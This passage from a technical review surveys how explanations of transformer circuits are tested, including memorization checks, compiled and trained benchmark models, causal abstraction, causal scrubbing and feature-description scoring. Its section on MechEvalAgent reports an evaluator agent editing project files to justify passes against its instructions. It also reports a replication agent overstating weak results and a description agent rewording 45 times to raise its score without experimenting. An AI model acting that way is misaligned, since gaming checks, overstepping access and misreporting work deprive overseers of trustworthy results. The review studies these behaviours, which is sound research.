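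The printed answer puts 16 of the key's 18 heads in the right groups. It omits the two negative name movers and wrongly adds heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, reproduced less of the circuit from memory. It correctly named 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but also listed head 7.6, which isn't in the circuit, and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

Claude more or less knew the paper's answers already, but this would have been easy to miss. It never mentioned during its analyses that it recognized the task, its scores weren't perfect, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's. It did occasionally use the paper's terms, as when the one-shot system described head 9.9 as a "name mover".

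A model can also do well by guessing. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said every time that it didn't recognize the circuit. Yet it often outlined an algorithm close to the published one, in which early heads link each object to its box and late heads retrieve the object. We can tell this was a guess because Claude suggested that retrieval happens in layers 8 to 11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29.

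Only a few behaviours have well-known circuits, which makes both problems worse. Newer models can probably recall these circuits better than Claude Opus 4.1 could, especially since all six answer keys are in Haklay and colleagues' appendix.

### Adding noise to the evidence

To see whether the systems were relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results on the Mary and John task. They shuffled the numbers in each result and gave the systems a mixture:

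$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Both systems did much worse once the noise level $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. A system that answered entirely from memory should do equally well at any noise level, so both must have been using the evidence.

Below that level, the noise made little difference. This isn't necessarily a sign of memory, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens, and the shuffle moves the 0.80 to "store".

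| Noise level $\alpha$ | "Mary" | "store" | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

If every prompt has its own shuffle, the false peak falls on a different word each time, but the right name always keeps a smaller peak. At a noise level of 0.7, someone comparing ten prompts could still notice this pattern without having read the paper.

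The test can't rule out that memory helped, because a system would fail on pure noise whether or not it remembered the six published roles. A system that remembers them needs only weak evidence to choose among them, whereas one that has never seen them has to think of the right role first. The agent is also instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow misleading results even when it remembers the right answer. A more direct test would be to give the system the results for head 9.9 under the name of an S-inhibition head and see whether its explanation matches the results or the name.

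Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer, based on swapping the weights of two heads. Another way to avoid these problems is to build a model whose circuit is known from the start.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. An *elementwise* operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A *select-aggregate* operation selects some positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

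One of their examples is the program for the running fraction of tokens that are "x". Slightly simplified, it has three lines:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input a, x, b, x, the first line gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The second line gives a matrix with a row for each position and a 1 for every position up to and including that one:

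$$\text{prevs}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third line averages the marks that each row selects, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr builds a graph of these operations, computes which values each one can produce, and translates each into an MLP layer or an attention head using a library of hand-designed parts. It then assigns the parts to layers. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. The compiled model for this program has a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The model has two attention layers and two MLP layers because the architecture requires them to alternate, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

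With a compiled model, nobody has to trust an earlier interpretation, because the program it was compiled from is the explanation. But compiled models are very different from trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and they never pack several features into the same directions. A method could do well on them by exploiting these differences.

### Training a network to follow the program

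In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make such models more realistic. They kept each program's circuit but trained a new, slightly larger network to implement it. Before training, they chose which component of the new network should carry each variable. During training, they applied the same intervention to the compiled model and the new network, and rewarded the new network for matching the compiled model's output.

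For example, both models might run on a, x, b, x, with the first MLP layer's output replaced by its output from a run on x, x, x, x. The compiled model would then give 1 at every position, so the new network should too.

This method, called interchange intervention training, has a loophole. It never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so the network can do some of the work there without being penalized. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second loss. Let $b$ and $s$ be two inputs, $y_b$ the right output for $b$, and $V$ a component without a variable. The extra loss is

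$$\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from the run on } s\big)$$

This extra loss is low only if replacing $V$ leaves the answer correct. Components outside the intended circuit often affected the output without the loss, but had almost no effect when it was added.

InterpBench contains 86 of these models. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models than the weights of compiled models are. ACDC, the automatic search for edges, also produced results on them that were closer to its results on ordinary models.

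Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate. Setting components outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed some outputs, while replacing them with their average did not. Zero ablation is known to be unreliable, however.

Training models this way can give them unusual properties. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models followed the program perfectly. This could explain why edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did poorly. The models are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm, while an ordinary language model uses the same components for many tasks.

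### Roles for 163 components

InterpBench tests whether a method finds the right components. To test explanations of those components, Khan and colleagues added a description of each component's role and called the result AgenticInterpBench. It has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. They left out the Mary and John task because agents might have memorized it.

The descriptions of each component's role come from the programs. In the running-fraction model, for example, InterpBench's records link the variable `is_x` to the first MLP layer and `frac_prevs` to head 2 of the second attention layer.

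Each component also has one of five general labels.

| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of a token | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, such as by counting | Attention head | 32 |
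| Router | Moves a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Here the MLP layer is an indicator and the head is an aggregator. HyVE, Khan and colleagues' agent, gave the MLP layer the right label when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of HyVE's descriptions of this layer earned the full 2 points. A description of the head earned only 1, because it added that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. We can see from the arithmetic that this would give wrong answers. If the head gave each "x" twice as much attention as any other token, the last output for a, x, b, x would be

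$$\frac{2+2}{1+2+1+2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The right answer is 1/2, which requires equal attention.

### How well HyVE scored

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models. They rescaled the description scores to run from 0 to 1, so the average includes half credit for partly correct descriptions.

| Language model | Right label | Description of component | Description of task |
|---|---|---|---|
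| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Labeling every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator, without running a model, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen3-Coder barely beats this baseline, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats it by only 15 percentage points.

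The component descriptions are a harder test, and there the best score is 0.59.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues used the lower score. To check the models' scoring, two people scored a sample of ten tasks with 17 components, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

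| | Between the two people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Description of component | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Description of task | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Quality of the validation plan | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The judges therefore seem reliable enough for scoring the descriptions, but not for deciding whether a planned experiment would test a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues left that score out of the benchmark. Both judges were also among the models being scored, so their ratings might have been biased towards their own answers. Each judge rated its own task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge rated them, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

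A program is a clearer standard for these judgments than a paper. In the running-fraction model, the judges could penalize a specific false statement about where the head attends. For the value fetchers, nobody could be sure whether the agent or the published label was wrong.

### Ten components in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which can add three numbers in prompts such as "12+30+7=". Other researchers had published a circuit for this task in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the three language models Khan and colleagues tested, so those models were less likely to have seen it in training.

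The published work located the circuit but didn't give the role of each component, so Khan and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, using interventions on 99 prompts that Llama had answered correctly. For example, removing the final-position output of head 16.21 lowered accuracy from 100% to 19%, and blocking the head's attention to the first number lowered it to 10%. Blocking its attention to the second or third number made no difference. They concluded that the head carries the first number to the end of the prompt.

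The test of HyVE used ten components, including four that look important under the logit lens but make almost no difference when removed. Three people then rated HyVE's descriptions by majority vote.

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench, but here it got only one component right. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on whether the benchmark scores predict performance on ordinary models.

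The difference between the two tests may explain part of it. On AgenticInterpBench, every component HyVE has to explain belongs to the circuit by design, so HyVE rarely loses points by assuming that a component matters. In the Llama circuit, this assumption is wrong for the four misleading components, and Gemini often took their logit-lens signals at face value. Two of the remaining heads are backups that matter little until other heads are disabled.

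The Llama test is more realistic, but its answer key is less certain because it depends on how Khan and colleagues interpreted their experiments. The keys for the six published circuits have a similar weakness. For one late MLP layer, Khan and colleagues could say only that it builds some arithmetic feature, because its output matched neither the answer nor the sum of any two of the numbers.

### Checking the work instead of the conclusion

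If nobody has explained a circuit, there is no known answer to score against, but it is still possible to check whether the experiments were sound and whether they support the conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that does this. It runs on Claude Code and checks a project's plan, code, data and report against a list of pass-or-fail items.

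- **Coherence:** the code follows the plan, and the recorded results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** the code runs, and a repeat of the experiments gives the same results to within 5%. The agent that repeats them can see the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.
- **Generalizability:** the finding holds in at least one example on another model and one new input.

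Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. In ten, a research agent tried to replicate published work, and in another ten it investigated open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. Human researchers carried out the last ten.

In a replication of the Mary and John circuit, the agent reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had remembered the published conclusion. The report could have received full marks in a replication-based evaluation because its conclusion matches the published one.

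MechEvalAgent found some problems only by running the code. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the reported correlation between the circuit's logits and the model's was 0.66. Rerunning the code gave 0.72, because the original run had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit. The human reviewer had found nothing wrong. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

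Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project to go through the same checklists. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for a research agent's project and around an hour for a human's. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the items, found 67 of the 87 failures they had found, and reported 51 more. When Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator only the report, or the code without permission to run it, agreement dropped to about 45% on average.

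Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures probably make the research look worse than it was, because an item could fail over a coding error that the research agent fixed a moment later, or because the report gave no error bars. The human projects passed 79% of the items, only slightly more than the agents' projects.

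The 51 extra failures also call for some caution. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which raises the number. Only one expert, a co-author of the study, reviewed each project. The experts did rate MechEvalAgent's reasoning at more than 4.7 out of 5.

The evaluator tended to pass the project where the checklist was ambiguous. In early runs, it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also missed problems that required a broader understanding of the project to notice. For example, a report on multilingual instructions gave a neuron's average effect as +0.13, but a human expert noticed that this number came from the translation task alone.

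An audit like this can be used on new circuits, and it makes remembered conclusions much less useful to an agent. But it can't establish whether a well-supported conclusion is true. HyVE's mistaken account of the running-fraction head might well pass, since the ablation HyVE planned would seem to support it. Khan and colleagues could recognize the false detail about attention because they had the program.

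## Testing an explanation against the model itself

An ordinary model doesn't come with a program that shows the correct explanation. Researchers can still write their explanation as a small algorithm, use it to predict the effect of an intervention, and check whether the model behaves as predicted.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, a researcher also has to specify which part of the network represents $x+y$, for example the output of a certain layer.

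The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). This is ordinary activation patching, except that the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, which then predicts an exact answer. Here the algorithm adds 4 + 5 from the second input to the 3 from the first, so the network should output 12.

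A single success proves little. All three numbers go up by 3 between these two inputs, so the answer would be 12 if the location held the sum of *any* two of them. Taking the activations from a run on (5, 9, 4) instead would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the location holds | Predicted answer, swap from (4, 5, 6) | Predicted answer, swap from (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 10 |
| $y$ | 9 | 13 |
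| $z$ | 9 | 7 |
| $x+y$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 18 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. If they do, and a second location passes the same test for $z$, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The first location may still contain traces of $z$, but they don't affect the answer.

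Trained networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test, which makes 32 swaps. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them, so it doesn't reach its right answers by the algorithm's steps.

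### Three-number addition in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger tried the addition example on a real model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested all seven hypotheses in the table at every layer.

A number may be spread over many neurons, so they didn't swap individual neurons or whole layers. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a set of directions $R$ to make the swaps match the algorithm as well as possible. If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length one, the swap is

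$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{first}}+R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{second}}-h_{\text{first}})$$

It replaces only the part of the activations that lies along those directions, of which there were up to 256.

Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped separately, so the model had not started adding. By layer 11, only the full sum could be swapped. In the layers between, each partial sum matched the model on some swaps and failed on others. The sum of the first two numbers matched best, probably because the model has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

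The hypothesis that the location holds the full sum scored 100% at every layer, even the early ones where the model hadn't added anything yet. The test only requires the swap to carry over everything that affects the answer, which it can do by moving three separate numbers. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of how the model adds.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how informative the hypothesis is. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest using different algorithms for different inputs, with the uninformative full-sum algorithm as a fallback, and reporting the share of inputs that don't need the fallback. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination of algorithms covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each algorithm alone covered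 less than half.

However, their program assigns inputs to an algorithm according to how well the swaps worked, so some of this improvement comes from the assignment itself. A rule that assigned inputs before the swaps were tested would be more convincing, because it could fail on new inputs.

### When the search is too flexible

Someone has to find the location before testing it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a poor search can miss an algorithm the network really uses. A search that is too powerful can seem to find an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

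Distributed alignment search is limited to linear directions in a layer's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function of the activations instead. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm perfectly. These assumptions include that the layer keeps different inputs distinct and that the later layers can produce every answer. Roughly, the function can then compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

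This also happens in practice. On the Mary and John task, accuracy reached 100% even for language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so there was no algorithm to find. As a model trained, simpler functions were enough to give a perfect match, which suggests that a good match means more if a simple function achieves it.

Restricting the search to linear directions avoids this result, but there is evidence that models store some information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the search should be. Experiments that swap the whole output of an attention head don't have this problem, because they involve no trained function.

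### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that many details of the input don't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests this by replacing everything that should be irrelevant, all at once, and measuring how well the model still performs.

Suppose a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether either is true. Component C does nothing useful. For the input (5, 6, 7), causal scrubbing works backwards from the output:

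1. D should give "true", so choose another input for which D should also give "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For that input, A should give "true" and B "false". Choose a new input for A whose first number is greater than 3, and one for B whose second number is not.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, and only the second to B. Take the other numbers they receive from random inputs.
4. Take C's output from a random input too, then run the rest of the model.

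If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before. With $L$ as the loss, the score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the model's loss when its inputs are paired with the wrong labels. A score of 100% means that the replacements did no harm on average.

Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks whether the nesting depth ever goes negative. The hypothesis scored 88% when it included an account of where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead included an account of the third head, and 72% when it included both. More detailed hypotheses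 allow more replacements, so they can fail in more ways. The test of the most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

They also tested the simple two-head account of induction on text where repeating a sequence tends to help, and it recovered only 35% of the performance. Revising the account to let the induction head match three tokens in a row and use more of the first layer's output, among other changes, raised this to 86%. Path patching later led to much the same conclusion.

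It's hard to say how good 72% is. One author later commented that they had thought they knew how to interpret these numbers but were confused about them. A low score means something is wrong or missing, but the missing part could be a minor detail or the main mechanism.

### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. In the addition example, it could replace the partial sum from (1, 2, 3) with the one from (2, 1, 7), since both are 3, but not with the one from (5, 9, 4). An interchange intervention can make either swap, and using the sum from (5, 9, 4) tests whether the answer changes by the right amount. However, causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that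 the other rejects.

For instance, causal scrubbing always accepts the hypothesis that every component matters and passes on everything it receives. This hypothesis allows no replacements, so the model's performance can't drop. Like the full-sum hypothesis, it passes the test because it rules out so little.

A false claim can also pass if its errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that should add up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores this number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random.

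| Last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 1 or −1 | Same number | 2 | 50% |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the errors one input at a time would reveal the mistake.

That check wouldn't help if two properties always occur together in the data. For example, if the right name came first in every test sentence, a head that attends to the first name would look the same as one that attends to the name that occurs only once. Redwood Research also warns that leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can make an incomplete explanation look complete.

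### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues wanted a test for their agent that didn't depend on published explanations. They reasoned that if two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. They swapped the query and key matrices, which set where the heads attend, and separately the value and output matrices, which set what the heads copy.

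After each exchange, they compare the model's predictions with the original ones. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Its square root is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance between two heads is the average for the two exchanges, measured on 40 examples of the task:

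$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

A good grouping should put heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The *silhouette score* measures this. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

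For example, a head with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$ scores 0.67, and one with the distances reversed scores −0.67. A grouping's score is the average over its heads. Random groupings tend to score below zero because $b$ is the distance to the nearest other group.

The table gives the results for the published groups, random groups, the agent's groups, and the one-shot system's groups. The last column is the Kendall correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups. It is 1 if both measures rank the groupings in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

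| Task | Random | Published | Agent: mean (best) | One-shot: mean (best) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
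| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

Both systems did better than chance on every task, and neither was clearly better than the other. The published groups usually scored above the systems' average but never above 0.21, so heads in the same published group are far from interchangeable.

In four of the tasks, more coherent groupings also tended to agree better with the published ones. There was no relationship for Pythia-160M ($p=0.81$), possibly because its published grouping separates three very similar heads. Merging them could make a grouping more coherent but reduce its agreement with the published one.

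The distance has weaknesses too. If two heads barely affect the answer, exchanging their weights will change little even if their roles differ. Two heads with the same role might fail the test because they are in different layers and take input in different forms. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

The test score also doesn't depend on the descriptions. If the agent swapped the labels "name movers" and "previous-token heads", its score would stay the same. Groups can therefore score well with poor labels, as in entity tracking. The published groups scored 0.17 there, far above either system's, although Haklay and colleagues had found that the "value fetcher" label fits many of the heads in the largest group poorly.

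### Turning a sentence into a prediction

Testing the description itself requires turning it into a prediction that could prove false. For example, there are at least three ways to test the claim that a head copies the name it attends to.

| Method | Possible prediction | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: a language model reads the description and predicts the component's activity | Which words in new sentences the head attends to | Whether the head affects the answer |
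| Steering: amplify or suppress the component | Amplifying the head's output raises the logit of that name | When the head normally does this |
| Program: write the claim as an algorithm and swap values | The head's output from a sentence about Alice raises the logit of "Alice" | Anything the program leaves out |

Simulation is the easiest method to automate, and researchers use it widely for features. But poor descriptions can score well, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found in a 2026 study of features in Gemma-2 2B. They started with Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that prompts a language model to describe a feature from text that activates it. When they checked 50 of Delphi's descriptions by hand, 19 failed. Seven of those described the text that activates the feature, although the feature's main role was to influence the next word.

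They then built an agent that could write its own test sentences, steer the model and revise its description of a feature. For 27 features, they compared the agent's descriptions with Delphi's and with those of human experts. In the detection test, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage activate the feature.

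| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The experts came last even though they could experiment on the model and had written their descriptions to cover edge cases and effects on the output. For one feature, Delphi's description was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but the expert's description scored 59%. For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a word related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%.

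Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra detail confuses the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The passages that activate a feature most strongly often seem to fit a clear pattern, but weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier. A description that covers them needs qualifications, which make it hard to apply as a simple rule. The study is small, and the researchers set the criteria by which the human descriptions are better. A stronger language model might also make better use of the detail.

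The scores affected the agent's behaviour too. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times, trying for a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have shown how a feature affects the next word, because describing that effect better didn't raise its score. The agent and Delphi both did worse than a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the one with the highest score.

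Steering would have tested what these scores miss, but its results depend on how strongly the researcher changes the feature. In the same study, the model wrote gibberish when the agent set the strength too high. Someone also has to decide whether the resulting text fits the description, and almost any text will fit a vague description.

A written program leaves less room for interpretation. A program that gave each "x" double weight was enough to show that HyVE's account of the running-fraction head was wrong. But HyVE had written only that the head attends "mainly" to "x", so whoever writes the program has to choose a weight. If the program fails, the problem may be the chosen weight rather than HyVE's original sentence.

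Causal scrubbing requires similar choices. It treats two values as interchangeable only if they are exactly equal, so it can't directly test a claim that a component represents a quantity approximately. It also needs other inputs that share the property the claim describes. If the claim concerns a particular name at three exact positions in a long text, the dataset may contain only one such text, leaving nothing to swap in.

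## When a component has no single role

Training doesn't require a component to do only one job, but describing a circuit as an algorithm assigns each component just one, as does a label such as "name mover". The label is partly a guess about how the component behaves on untested text.

### A label that fits less than half the time

Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of the passages they checked.

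The label has some basis, since a head that attended at random in a passage of 100 tokens would pick out the previous token only about 1% of the time. Tigges and colleagues' 10% cut-off for assigning roles also doesn't require a head to perform its role every time. But anyone who used this label to predict where head 2.6 attends in a new passage would be wrong more often than right.

It is unclear what the head does in the other 58% of passages. It may have a second role, or it may be idle. An idle head usually attends to the first token, but Haklay and colleagues' attention tool leaves that token out and rescales the other weights. If they did the same in this check, an idle head would seem to attend to some arbitrary word. The head may also be reliable where the circuit uses it, at the word after the first "John". A label that included this condition would be narrower and easier to test.

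### The same heads in a second task

Merullo and colleagues looked for roles that carry over from one task to another. In GPT-2 Medium, they traced the circuits for the Mary and John task and the coloured-objects task, keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 appeared in both. Only the Mary and John task used the three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover, and only the coloured-objects task used the three content gatherers. Many of the heads that copy names also copy colours, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them.

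The S-inhibition heads seem to do the same job in the colours task as in the names task, but it helps only in the names task. There, they steer the name movers away from the name that occurs twice. In the colours task, no colour in the list occurs twice, so they have nothing to single out. They attend to all the colours in the list and to the answer in the worked example at the start of the prompt, and their signal spreads across all of these words. Replacing their outputs in this task even improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%.

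Merullo and colleagues tested this by adjusting four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in the names task. Accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later mover heads changed as the names circuit had led them to expect. This is good evidence for a general role, because the prediction came from a different task. However, the result shows what the heads can do with a clear signal, which the model does not normally produce.

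Roles carry over less well between models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to names generally and make the right answer less likely. The negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit. This helps the model so much that path patching ranked head 19.1 as the most important head for the task.

### One job behind a puzzling label

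Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small can improve the model's predictions, even though it looks like a mistake when it lowers the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the head by studying it on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

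In the Mary and John task, the name movers have already predicted "Mary", a word from earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the score for "Mary". It does the same thing as in the proverb, but this time the copied word is the right answer.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of tokens, it would attend most to that token.

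To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average KL divergence from the original predictions after this change, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The share explained is

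$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}=76.9\%$$

Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in the head's output. The account also leaves open exactly when the head suppresses a word and how strongly. But it describes the head's main role across the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on, which no explanation based on a single task can do.

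### Heads that compensate for each other

Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small hardly harms the model, because other heads take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested as the cause of such compensation.

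Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on general text. They compared the change in the right token's logit after an ablation with the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, and an analyst who relied on the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

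Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. When the same head was ablated, the rest of the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another. A simple correction, such as adding back a fixed percentage, therefore would not fix the results of single ablations.

Some of the repair doesn't come from a substitute at all. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

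$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

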